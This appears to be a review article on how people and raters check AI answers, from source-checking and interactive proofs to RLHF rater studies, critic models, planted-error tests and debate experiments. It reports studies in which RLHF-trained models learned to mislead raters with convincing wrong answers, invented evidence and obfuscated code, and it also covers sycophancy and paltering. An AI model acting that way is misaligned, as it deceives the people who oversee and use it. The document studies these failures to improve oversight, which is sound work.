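**Contradictions** helped people notice some errors. Three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

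A reader can notice that 213 is about half of 430 without knowing anything about South America. However, this comparison rests on only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways, and most people still accepted the contradictory answers. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions, which would help people who read quickly.

### What people check in practice

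Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Some of this difference may be because careful people are more likely to open sources. Those who opened a source also spent about a minute longer on the question.

Yazan and colleagues found no such association between opening web pages and better answers, but they used questions on which sources conflict. Theta's links were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

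Assistants don't always choose good sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026) compared four assistants on 100 claims about topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics. The New Jersey Institute of Technology reports that its researchers examined more than 14,000 search results and found that Google's AI summaries were often inconsistent. The summaries sometimes used disreputable sites and left out better ones that block Google's AI training bots.

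People may check an AI answer only against the sources the assistant picked. Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, watched 30 adults look into everyday questions about science, health and food, using both Google and Microsoft's Bing-Chat, which cites web pages. With Bing-Chat, many participants checked whether it had summarised its sources accurately, instead of looking for other sources and comparing them. They also often trusted a source because they recognised the website's name.

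*Who says that's true?*, a summary for general readers, adds that everyone talked with the bot, but almost no one challenged the answer, asked for evidence or asked why it had chosen those sources.

Comparing an answer with its sources can expose an invented quotation or a misread page, but not a poor choice of pages. If an assistant accurately summarises the FDA's page on ibuprofen and aspirin, a reader who checks that page will find nothing wrong and won't learn that the NHS gives different advice.

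The study was small and took place in the summer of 2023, when few people in the country had used a chatbot more than once or twice. People may question chatbots more now, but it isn't clear how much that would help. Kim and colleagues point out that models often change their answers when challenged. A user who can't judge the first answer may not be able to judge the new one.

#### Experts also leave things unchecked

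For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues asked ten scientists with 10 to 45 years of research experience to assess AI answers about their own papers. Each scientist wrote twelve questions, and a system built on Mixtral, a fairly small open model, answered them. In a two-hour session, the scientists first read the answers and commented freely, then went through a checklist of 34 questions about specific kinds of error.

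Without the checklist, all ten scientists noticed that the system had misinterpreted their papers. Only one deliberately checked whether the citations were correct. Another noticed a wrong citation by chance because it had an error in the scientist's own name. With the checklist, most found invented citation details (the paper reports eight, though its text names only five).

The checklist may not explain all of the improvement, because the scientists were looking at the answers for a second time. They also found the checklist tiring. Still, the result shows that experts can fail to look for errors they know enough to find. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that many didn't know how often models invent citations, and that checking references is a lot of work in a short session. The first explanation fits John and colleagues' finding that law students who had encountered invented citations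 said they checked citations more often.

A novice could have found some of the errors the experts missed. In an earlier part of the study, the system cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. Anyone with the papers could see that those references were wrong. But a novice couldn't have told that the system had mixed up two technical concepts.

### Accepting a claim only after a series of checks

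Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose rules for when a conversation with a model gives the user good reason to accept its claim. They adapt the interactive proof from computer science, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions and tests the replies. Here the model is the prover and the user is the verifier. The user doesn't need to trust the model or know how it found its answer, but every check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model replies.

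Suppose a model claims that multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers), A and B, gives a third, C. Doing the whole multiplication by hand is laborious, but the user can check C like this:

1. Toss a coin for each column.
2. Add up the columns of C that came up heads.
3. Add up the same columns of B, and multiply A by the result.
4. Compare the two answers.

If C is right, they always match. Suppose the correct C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model wrote 51 instead of 50. Two of the four possible results of two coin tosses include the second column, and both expose the error. With several errors, some might cancel out, but a wrong C still passes at most half the time.

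People also make mistakes when they check. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest probability that the user does the check correctly. Then:

probability that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c(1 − q)

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.99, a false claim has a 0.505 chance of passing one check. A user who wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim needs five passed checks, because 0.505⁵ is 3.3%, while 0.505⁴ is 6.5%. A true claim passes all five at least 95% of the time (0.99⁵), provided the model always supplies what the user needs.

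If the user gets one check in ten wrong, a claim must pass six checks to meet the 5% target. A true claim is then guaranteed only a 53% chance of passing all six. More checks make the user less likely to accept a false claim, but also give them more chances to reject a true one.

The method works well for matrices because each check has at least a 50% chance of revealing any error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also consider a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two sessions at once. A user who checks one requirement at random each time, and gets one check in ten wrong, needs 332 checks to reach the same 5% target. Going through the whole list once would be quicker. Advice about medicines may be more like the schedule, since a single overlooked fact can make it wrong.

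The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The claim must be definitely true or false, and it must stay the same throughout. If the model revises its answer, the user has to start again.
- There must be a known limit on how often a false claim passes each check, whatever the model replies. For the schedule, this requires a complete list of requirements.
- The user must have a known minimum chance of doing each check correctly, even if the model's replies are confusing. An average success rate from other people isn't enough.
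- The user must have time for enough checks and must reject the claim if it fails one. Questions that only clarify the answer don't count as checks.
- For true claims to get through, the model must usually give the user what they need to do the check.

Nobody has tested the proposal on people, and earlier experiments by Saunders and colleagues give reason for doubt. In those experiments, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

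Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also report simulations in which one language model questioned another freely, without checks of this kind. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Sonnet 4.6 about difficult science questions, it accepted 67% of the right first answers without a revision and 15% of the wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones. Another pair of models did better on the harder exam, accepting 73.5% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones. Questioning can help, but not reliably when the material is too hard for the questioner.

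### What someone with no knowledge of the subject can use

The person with the headache has been told, wrongly, that they can take ibuprofen with their aspirin whenever they like. If the assistant explains that both are common painkillers that people often take safely, the person can't tell that the explanation leaves out something important unless they already know that timing matters. A second AI criticizing the answer could bring up the timing, but the person would then have to decide which AI to believe.

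A link to the FDA's consumer page would help more, because the page recommends asking a doctor about the timing, which the person could do without knowing anything about enzymes. But the person would have to open the page, and the assistant would have to choose one that mentions the problem.

Looking for contradictions would catch an assistant that says the timing doesn't matter and later recommends waiting eight hours, but not one that is consistently wrong.

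The person could also use a checklist that asks whether their aspirin is coated, when they take it and what other medicines they use. They couldn't have written these questions themselves, but a pharmacist could write them once for everyone, and the person could answer most of them from the box. The list might also supply some of the checks for an interactive proof, but the proof's guarantee would also require a limit on how often bad advice passes those checks, and nobody has established one.

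The aids that can help someone who knows nothing about the subject are therefore good sources, contradictions and ready-made checklists. Sources and checklists work because someone who knows the subject wrote them. The user still has to decide to use them, and most people in the experiment with Theta never opened a source. An assistant could ask the checklist questions before answering, so the user wouldn't have to think of them, but the user would then depend on the assistant to apply the answers correctly.

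## Studies of paid raters: what they miss and what training does with it

A company can screen its raters, train them and pay them more for being right, but it can't do this with users. According to the theory above, training on the raters' verdicts can still go wrong if some styles of answering hide errors unusually well and the model learns those styles. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct test of this with human raters.

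### Do errors become harder to catch?

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long text by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The experiment went like this:

1. The researchers took two small open models of 7 billion parameters, one for each task, and taught them to imitate good examples.
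2. They trained the models further by reinforcement learning, with a reward meant to stand in for raters' approval.
3. Raters judged outputs from before and after step 2, without knowing which were which.
4. The researchers compared the verdicts with the ground truth. For the texts, this was the answer that several people had settled on without a time limit. For the programs, it was a full set of tests, 34 per problem on average.

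They tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgments of answers to this kind of question. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies.

For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they simulated one. Because raters in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, the simulated model rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Its scores correlated with the raters' verdicts almost as strongly as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63), but the training itself used no rater's verdicts.

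The 35 people who judged the reading answers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They could read the text and had three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. So these raters had the material and the relevant skills, but mainly lacked time.

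| | Reading, reward from verdicts on this task | Reading, reward from general preferences | Programming, simulated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken verdicts, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

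Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward, the raters' detection rate fell from 59% to 35%, and they judged fewer answers correctly than they would have by guessing at random. The rates for accepting wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise isn't due to the model failing on different questions.

The raters worked at least as hard after the model's training as before it. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Yet over 70% of the readers and nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes once the model had been trained, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

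Judging by the raters' comments, the trained reading models backed wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented, and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes raters look for first. Having fewer contradictions is particularly unhelpful, since Kim and colleagues found that contradictions help people notice errors in subjects they know nothing about.

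When Wen and colleagues also trained models on the ground truth instead of a stand-in for approval, correctness improved and the raters' false positives increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What the reward model could see

The study became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found two problems with the reading task.

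First, the reward models weren't given the text. They scored an answer from the question, the two options and the argument, so they could detect whether the argument sounded good but not whether it was true. Second, the model being trained was given only the first few hundred words of the text. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened texts didn't contain enough to settle the question. Since the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, training could do little to raise the scores except make the arguments sound better.

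Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole text, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened texts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on the choice of model.

They repeated only the general-preferences set-up, one of three, and did not rerun the part with human raters. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

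*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, was published with a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately withheld the text from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. Their original paper mentions neither limitation and presents the training as standard practice.

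The critics seem right that the reading experiment doesn't show what RLHF does when the reward model has the information it needs. But the human results still stand: models trained to satisfy an evaluator that lacked the text fooled people who had the text and three minutes to use it. Evaluators can also lack necessary information in practice. A rater who judges a reply about ibuprofen doesn't know which kind of aspirin the user takes, and a reward model trained on the rater's choices lacks that information too.

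*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that got the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. In a test about marketplace products, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured also became more common, including unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with literally true statements. This fits the pattern, but an increase in misleading language doesn't show that raters missed errors.

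### Sycophancy that was there before the raters

People often like being agreed with, so raters' preferences are a plausible cause of sycophancy too, and OpenAI suspected that users' thumbs-up clicks contributed to it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked when sycophancy appears during training, using three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers publish copies from each stage. A model first learns to predict text, then imitates example replies, and then learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

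At each stage, the researchers gave the models three tests. The first measured how often a model abandoned a right answer when the user pushed back, and the second measured how often it sided with an opinion the user had stated. The third checked for flattering habits in personal advice, such as accepting the user's version of events without question.

By the end of the imitation stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged. OLMo 3's score rose more, by 11.7 points, in its final stage, which used rewards for verifiable answers.

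Raters may still be partly responsible for the sycophancy. Larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the example data, so it could have carried raters' tastes. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace this influence. They also found that, in all three model families, a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy was stronger in the preferred replies than in the rejected ones. The preferences therefore did seem to favour sycophancy, but they could add little to what the models already had.

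The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Wen and colleagues' raters hadn't told the model what they believed, so it couldn't agree with their views and could only make wrong answers more convincing. A model can get better at falsely assuring users that ibuprofen and aspirin are fine together at any time without becoming more likely to change its answer when a user objects.

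The training methods also differed. Wen and colleagues' models wrote new answers throughout training and learned from those that scored well, so they could find new ways to score well by chance. The three open models learned preferences from pairs of existing replies, which probably gives them less chance to do this. A useful study would take both measurements on the same model, trained each way.

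In both studies, much of the problem existed before preference training. Wen and colleagues' readers accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers from a model that had only imitated examples. Better raters could keep preference training from making the problem worse, but they would do little to correct what a model had already learned from examples.

### Would experts be better raters?

An obvious remedy is to hire people who know the subject. *COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) compared how users and experts rated lifestyle advice from an AI system built into a Dutch diary app for cancer patients and survivors. The system looks for patterns in a user's diary, such as in their sleep and mood, and combines them with information from a cancer website.

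Nineteen users each rated an answer based on their own diary. Six specialists from the cancer website rated 50 answers, with two judging each one. Two of the researchers, acting as developers, checked individual statements from ten answers. The groups assessed the same system but not the same set of answers, so small differences between their results may not mean much.

Both users and experts were broadly positive. They differed most on tone, which users rated 4.32 out of 5 and experts 3.73. Some experts found the advice condescending or unsympathetic, and many of their remarks were that the language was too difficult for a general audience, though the users found it easy to follow. The experts may have been thinking of a wider range of patients, since Ng and colleagues suspect that their users were better educated than most. Neither group is simply wrong, so a developer would have to decide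 whose view of tone should count.

Expertise should matter most when judging correctness. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the experts' agreement was 0.60 for correctness and 0.15 for tone. Even so, individual experts' average correctness scores ranged from 2.75 to 4.88, which Ng and colleagues attribute mainly to some experts being stricter.

But the developers found that 21% of the statements about users' diaries didn't match the diaries. They also couldn't find a source on the website for 22% of the statements that gave background or advice, though half of these were harmless elaborations, such as listing nuts and yoghurt as foods rich in protein. They found no harmful advice. The users' and experts' ratings showed little sign of these faults.

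Whatever their expertise, the experts had little chance of noticing the mistakes about the diaries, because they weren't allowed to see them for privacy reasons. The users knew their own diaries, but they rated whether the answer fitted their situation, not whether each statement was accurate.

Even people with everything they needed found it hard to agree on errors. When the two developers first checked statements about the diaries separately, their agreement was 85% for sound statements but only 48% for faulty ones. They then discussed the disagreements to reach a verdict.

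Careful selection of raters can still change the results substantially. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of human ratings used for RLHF. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters also leaned in one direction, so hiring more people like them wouldn't have averaged out their mistakes. There may be no ground truth for judgements of harm, and the study doesn't show that the remaining raters were right.

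### Writing down what experts know

Expert time is expensive, and training can require far more judgments than a few specialists could give. One solution is to have experts write down how they judge an answer and let a model apply their instructions.

Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026), in *HelpBench*, did this for 450 questions about online privacy, safety and security, based on Reddit posts. For each question, a researcher with more than ten years' experience in the field drafted a list of facts that a reply should include or avoid, and another checked it. A reply's score is the share of possible points it earns for including the right facts and avoiding the wrong ones.

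One question is why a "bridge" can hide someone's use of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, if governments can find bridges too. Leaving aside tone and clarity, replies are graded against a list of facts worth 21 points. A reply loses 5 points if it says that bridges don't hide the use of Tor, and 3 if it says that governments can easily block every bridge. A reply that includes all the right facts but makes the first mistake still scores 16 points, or 76%. One with none of the right facts and neither mistake scores 38%, because it keeps the 8 points for avoiding the mistakes. An average score can therefore look reassuring even when the reply contains a serious error.

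An AI model that applied these lists matched the experts closely on facts (a correlation of 0.96) and less closely on tone and clarity (0.78). Meiklejohn and colleagues adjusted the model's instructions until the match stopped improving, so it might match the experts slightly less well on new questions.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, wrote general standards instead of a list for each question. They showed senior experts examples of AI output, asked them to explain their judgements, and turned the recurring reasons into standards. Other experts used the standards to label a set of replies. The researchers then adjusted an automatic evaluator until it reproduced those labels about as well as another expert would, or stopped improving.

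The researchers tested this on AI answers about the news. Agreement between two experts was 0.83 and 0.69 on two measures of source quality and 0.72 on political neutrality, again on a scale where 0 is chance. The automatic evaluator scored 0.81 and 0.97 on source quality and 0.86 on neutrality, but on a different scale, which combines the share of relevant cases it found with the share of its flags that were correct. The evaluator did much better on source quality than leading models that hadn't been adjusted to match experts. The researchers work for, or with, Forum AI, which builds such evaluators, so they have an interest in the result.

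These evaluators make expert judgement cheaper, but they have the same gaps. If no expert thought to list the aspirin's coating, the evaluator probably won't penalise a reply that leaves it out. Experts also have to agree well enough to produce labels. When Goldfarb and colleagues couldn't get a larger group of experts to agree, they took a majority vote, which gives the evaluator a label to reproduce but doesn't show who was right. Like Meta's reward model, such an evaluator could also become unreliable if training optimised too hard for its scores.

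### Giving raters a critic

Another approach keeps the human rater but uses a model to flag possible errors. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that this makes checking easier. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but if a model points to a line and gives an input that makes the program fail, the rater can try that input.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques written by a model help raters find flaws in summaries. According to Leike, raters found more flaws when they could read the critiques, whether the summary was written by a model, by a person, or by a person who had deliberately included a subtle flaw. At the time, Leike described the effect as fairly subtle.

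In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code. The models caught many bugs but also reported some that didn't exist. Raters working with a model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone, so the raters were filtering out some of its mistakes.

Invented faults matter because most replies may be right. Suppose raters see 1,000 replies, of which 100 are wrong. Without a critic, they reject 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. With a critic, they reject 70% of the wrong ones but also 35% of the right ones, because some of its false alarms persuade them. The detection rate has gone up from 40% to 70%, but the raters now reject 315 good replies instead of 90, and their overall accuracy has dropped from 85% to 65.5%. (These figures are only an illustration.)

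Raters who can test each criticism, as programmers often can by running the code, can discard most of the false alarms. A rater without medical training who reads that a reply "ignores the risk of kidney damage" can't easily tell whether that is a serious omission or irrelevant to the patient. Critiques should therefore help most when raters lack time and least when they lack knowledge.

Leike hopes to extend the method by having people use AI assistants they can check to help them check more capable ones, and so on. He acknowledges that the difficulty is knowing when to trust the assistant. Developers would have to train it on tasks that people can't evaluate directly, and it may learn which of its mistakes nobody can catch.

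### Testing evaluators with planted errors

To find out whether a critic or any other aid works, researchers need hard, realistic questions. But those are the questions for which they often don't know the right answer. Leike describes a way around this, which he credits to William Saunders:

1. Take a real question and a model's reply to it.
2. Have a person or a model plant an error in a copy of the reply.
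3. Choose at random whether an evaluator sees the original or the altered copy, and never show them both.
4. Give some evaluators the aid and others none.
5. Ask each evaluator which version they have or, better, ask them to find the planted error.

For the person with the headache, the planted error could be "three hours" instead of "eight". The researchers don't need to know whether the original reply is perfect, because they know the copy is worse. The test can therefore be used more widely than one that needs experts to supply the right answers. Researchers can also use the originals to count the false alarms an aid causes, although an evaluator who objects to an original may have found a real error in it.

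The test is only as good as the planted errors. In the experiment on summaries, the flaws people planted weren't very hard to find. Leike suggests discarding the errors that people notice and keeping the rest. A model could plant subtler errors, but then evaluators, or an AI helping them, may learn to recognise the style of an altered passage without understanding what is wrong with it. An audience member raised this objection with Leike, who agreed that how much it would matter was an open question.

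Another problem with randomly planted errors is that they haven't gone through any training that rewards escaping detection. Wen and colleagues' readers caught far fewer of the model's wrong answers after it was trained than before, so a test based on the earlier model's errors would have made those readers look much more reliable than they turned out to be. Developers could reduce this risk by repeating the test with errors from the newly trained model, though they would need to know the correct answers to identify those errors.

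Wen and colleagues found a similar gap with an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. In an earlier study, this kind of detector spotted flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write them. But it did little better than chance on the wrong programs written by Wen and colleagues' RLHF-trained model.

### When experts can't settle the answer

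All these remedies need somebody, at some point, who can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied the task of choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals, which even specialists find hard. Many such proposals concern risks from future systems, so nobody can look up the right answer.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another agreed only 53% of the time; chance would give 50%.

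Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only in comparisons where the researcher had discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence, and these were fewer than a fifth of the total. Baig and colleagues also required the researcher's scores to differ by at least two points out of five. These and other filters left 92 pairs, on which they estimated that human experts would match the chosen answer 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested matched it 60% of the time.

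So the 77% applies to unusually clear cases, and it measures agreement with another researcher, not accuracy. Suppose each pair does have a right answer, and each researcher finds it with probability a, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If researchers agreed 77% of the time, each would be right about 87% of the time. At the original agreement rate of 53%, each would be right about 62% of the time. But researchers who share the same misconceptions could agree often and still be wrong. The estimate is also uncertain, since agreement was 83% when Baig and colleagues counted only the 50 of 92 pairs that another researcher had scored in full.

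More time would probably help somewhat. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. In 17% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analysed, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Careful reading or a well-chosen expert could fix many of these problems.

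However, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and another 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Hiring more researchers would only add more opinions on these points. Running the research might settle some of the factual disagreements, but only after the company had chosen between the proposals.

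## Debate and consultancy experiments with human judges

To test a way of supervising AI, researchers need questions that the supervisor can't answer but somebody else can. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a kind of experiment for this purpose called sandwiching, which uses a task that the AI can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. In Cotra's medical example, non-experts try to get reliable answers from the AI, and experts step in only at the end to check how accurate those answers are.

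Nobody could do that final check for an AI that knew more than every expert, so researchers hope to find a method for non-experts that is reliable enough to use without it.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with exam questions and long stories. An answer key replaced the experts, and the participants' only method was to chat with the AI.

| | Specialist exam questions | Questions about a long story |
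|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The AI alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the AI did better together than either did alone. But participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because they knew too little to check them. They also learned the right answer after each question, which a real supervisor couldn't do.

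Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suggested a less encouraging reason for the gain. On the exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the AI were less likely to answer correctly. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest. This would score higher than either the person or the AI alone without anyone catching an error, and the advantage over the AI would disappear once the AI knew everything the person knew. But people may also have had longer conversations about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove they did this.

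### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which developers train two AIs to win over a human judge. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the AIs should learn that being honest wins debates.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which someone asks where to go on vacation. One AI recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which is warmer. The first points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person doesn't have to think of passports, because each AI has a reason to bring up whatever the other left out.

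A debate can also settle a question that would take the judge far too long to work out. Suppose an AI claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are really 168. The judge can't count them all but can check whether a single number is prime. The debate could go like this:

1. The first AI has to say how many of the primes are below 500 and how many above. The judge checks that the two figures add up to 170.
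2. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the figures must be wrong too. The second AI points to it.
3. The first AI has to split that half in the same way, and so on.
4. After about ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks.

Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. They present this as an analogy, since people aren't algorithms and most arguments aren't calculations.

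### Arguments too tangled to refute

The method for counting primes works because the second AI can always tell which half is wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a problem that can arise when it can't, which they called obfuscated arguments. A debater may support a false conclusion with a long chain of plausible steps. The opponent knows the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake, but can't find it.

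If an argument has 100 steps and one is flawed, an opponent who has to guess will pick the flawed step 1% of the time. The judge then sees a detailed argument and an opponent who keeps objecting to steps that turn out to be fine. Rejecting every long argument wouldn't help, because some true conclusions need long arguments.

The judge may decide wrongly even if the opponent finds the mistake. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow down to one inference full of terms the judge doesn't know. People can sometimes check the logic of such an inference without understanding the terms, but a debater might hide a flaw they would miss. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues therefore left it to experiments to settle whether people judge well enough for debate to work.

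### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Alicia Parrish and colleagues published the first two experiments in 2022. People wrote the arguments, and judges answered hard questions about long stories that they didn't have enough time to read properly. Debate didn't help the judges, whether it lasted one round or two.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let debates run longer and kept the story from the judge entirely. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's student debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge saw a question about a science fiction story and two possible answers. Each debater had read the story and argued for one answer. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge could comment, ask questions, and continue the debate or end it.

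In consultancy, the judge talked to one person, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the consultancies. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimate that a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers.

Judges also received a score based on their confidence, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes and a small one for each extra round. A judge who immediately said "50–50" would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies, so on this measure the consultancy judges did worse on average than if they had said "50–50" immediately.

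In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debate, the debater with the right answer had missed a chance to use good evidence. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could respond to the other. This may help explain why Parrish and colleagues' shortest debates did not help judges.

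Khan, Hughes and colleagues repeated the comparison with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that seemed most persuasive. Twenty-one people made 953 judgements, again about stories they hadn't read.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% |
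| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as debater | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo as debater | 88% | 78% |

People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%. Judges who could question the AI debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript. Khan and colleagues found that the judges who only read transcripts were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and that 94% of those confident verdicts were right.

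Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate when GPT-4 was the debater, probably because it debated badly. It often repeated quotations, and it defended wrong answers so poorly that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Better debaters made debate more useful in the other two comparisons.

### What these judges were missing

In both of these experiments, the judges were at a disadvantage because they couldn't see the text, not because they were less educated. This was deliberate. Few AIs knew more than people in 2018, so Irving and colleagues suggested imitating a smarter debater by giving the debater information that the judge couldn't see.

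Michael and colleagues left out questions that one or two sentences from the story could settle, but judges still did well after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story. Khan and colleagues stress that their result depends on the verified quotations, because without them the debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story.

Hidden-text experiments like these don't show how well people would judge a debate about ibuprofen and aspirin. In that debate, both AIs could quote the FDA accurately and still disagree about how its advice applies to a particular person.

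### Judges who don't know the subject

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came closer to this situation. Their 507 participants were members of the public who judged claims about ten developments in science and technology, such as mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In the basic version, each person did the following:

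1. They chose between two general statements, for example that people have, or have not, built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound.
2. They chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence. One said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other said that it funded exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable.
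3. They read a three-round debate in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the specific statements. In consultancy, they questioned a single copy that defended one of them.
4. They chose between the specific statements again.

The researchers told participants not to look anything up, and the debaters had no verified quotations. One AI said that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976, and the other argued that a country can't ban something that doesn't really exist. A reader who has never heard of Concorde has to decide which AI to believe, much like Goldman's novice listening to two experts.

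| | Participants | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant. Consultancy made no clear difference to accuracy, but it raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

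#### Why they started below chance

With two options, people who know nothing should be right about half the time. The debate group scored only 41.3% at first because of how the researchers chose the participants and wrote the statements.

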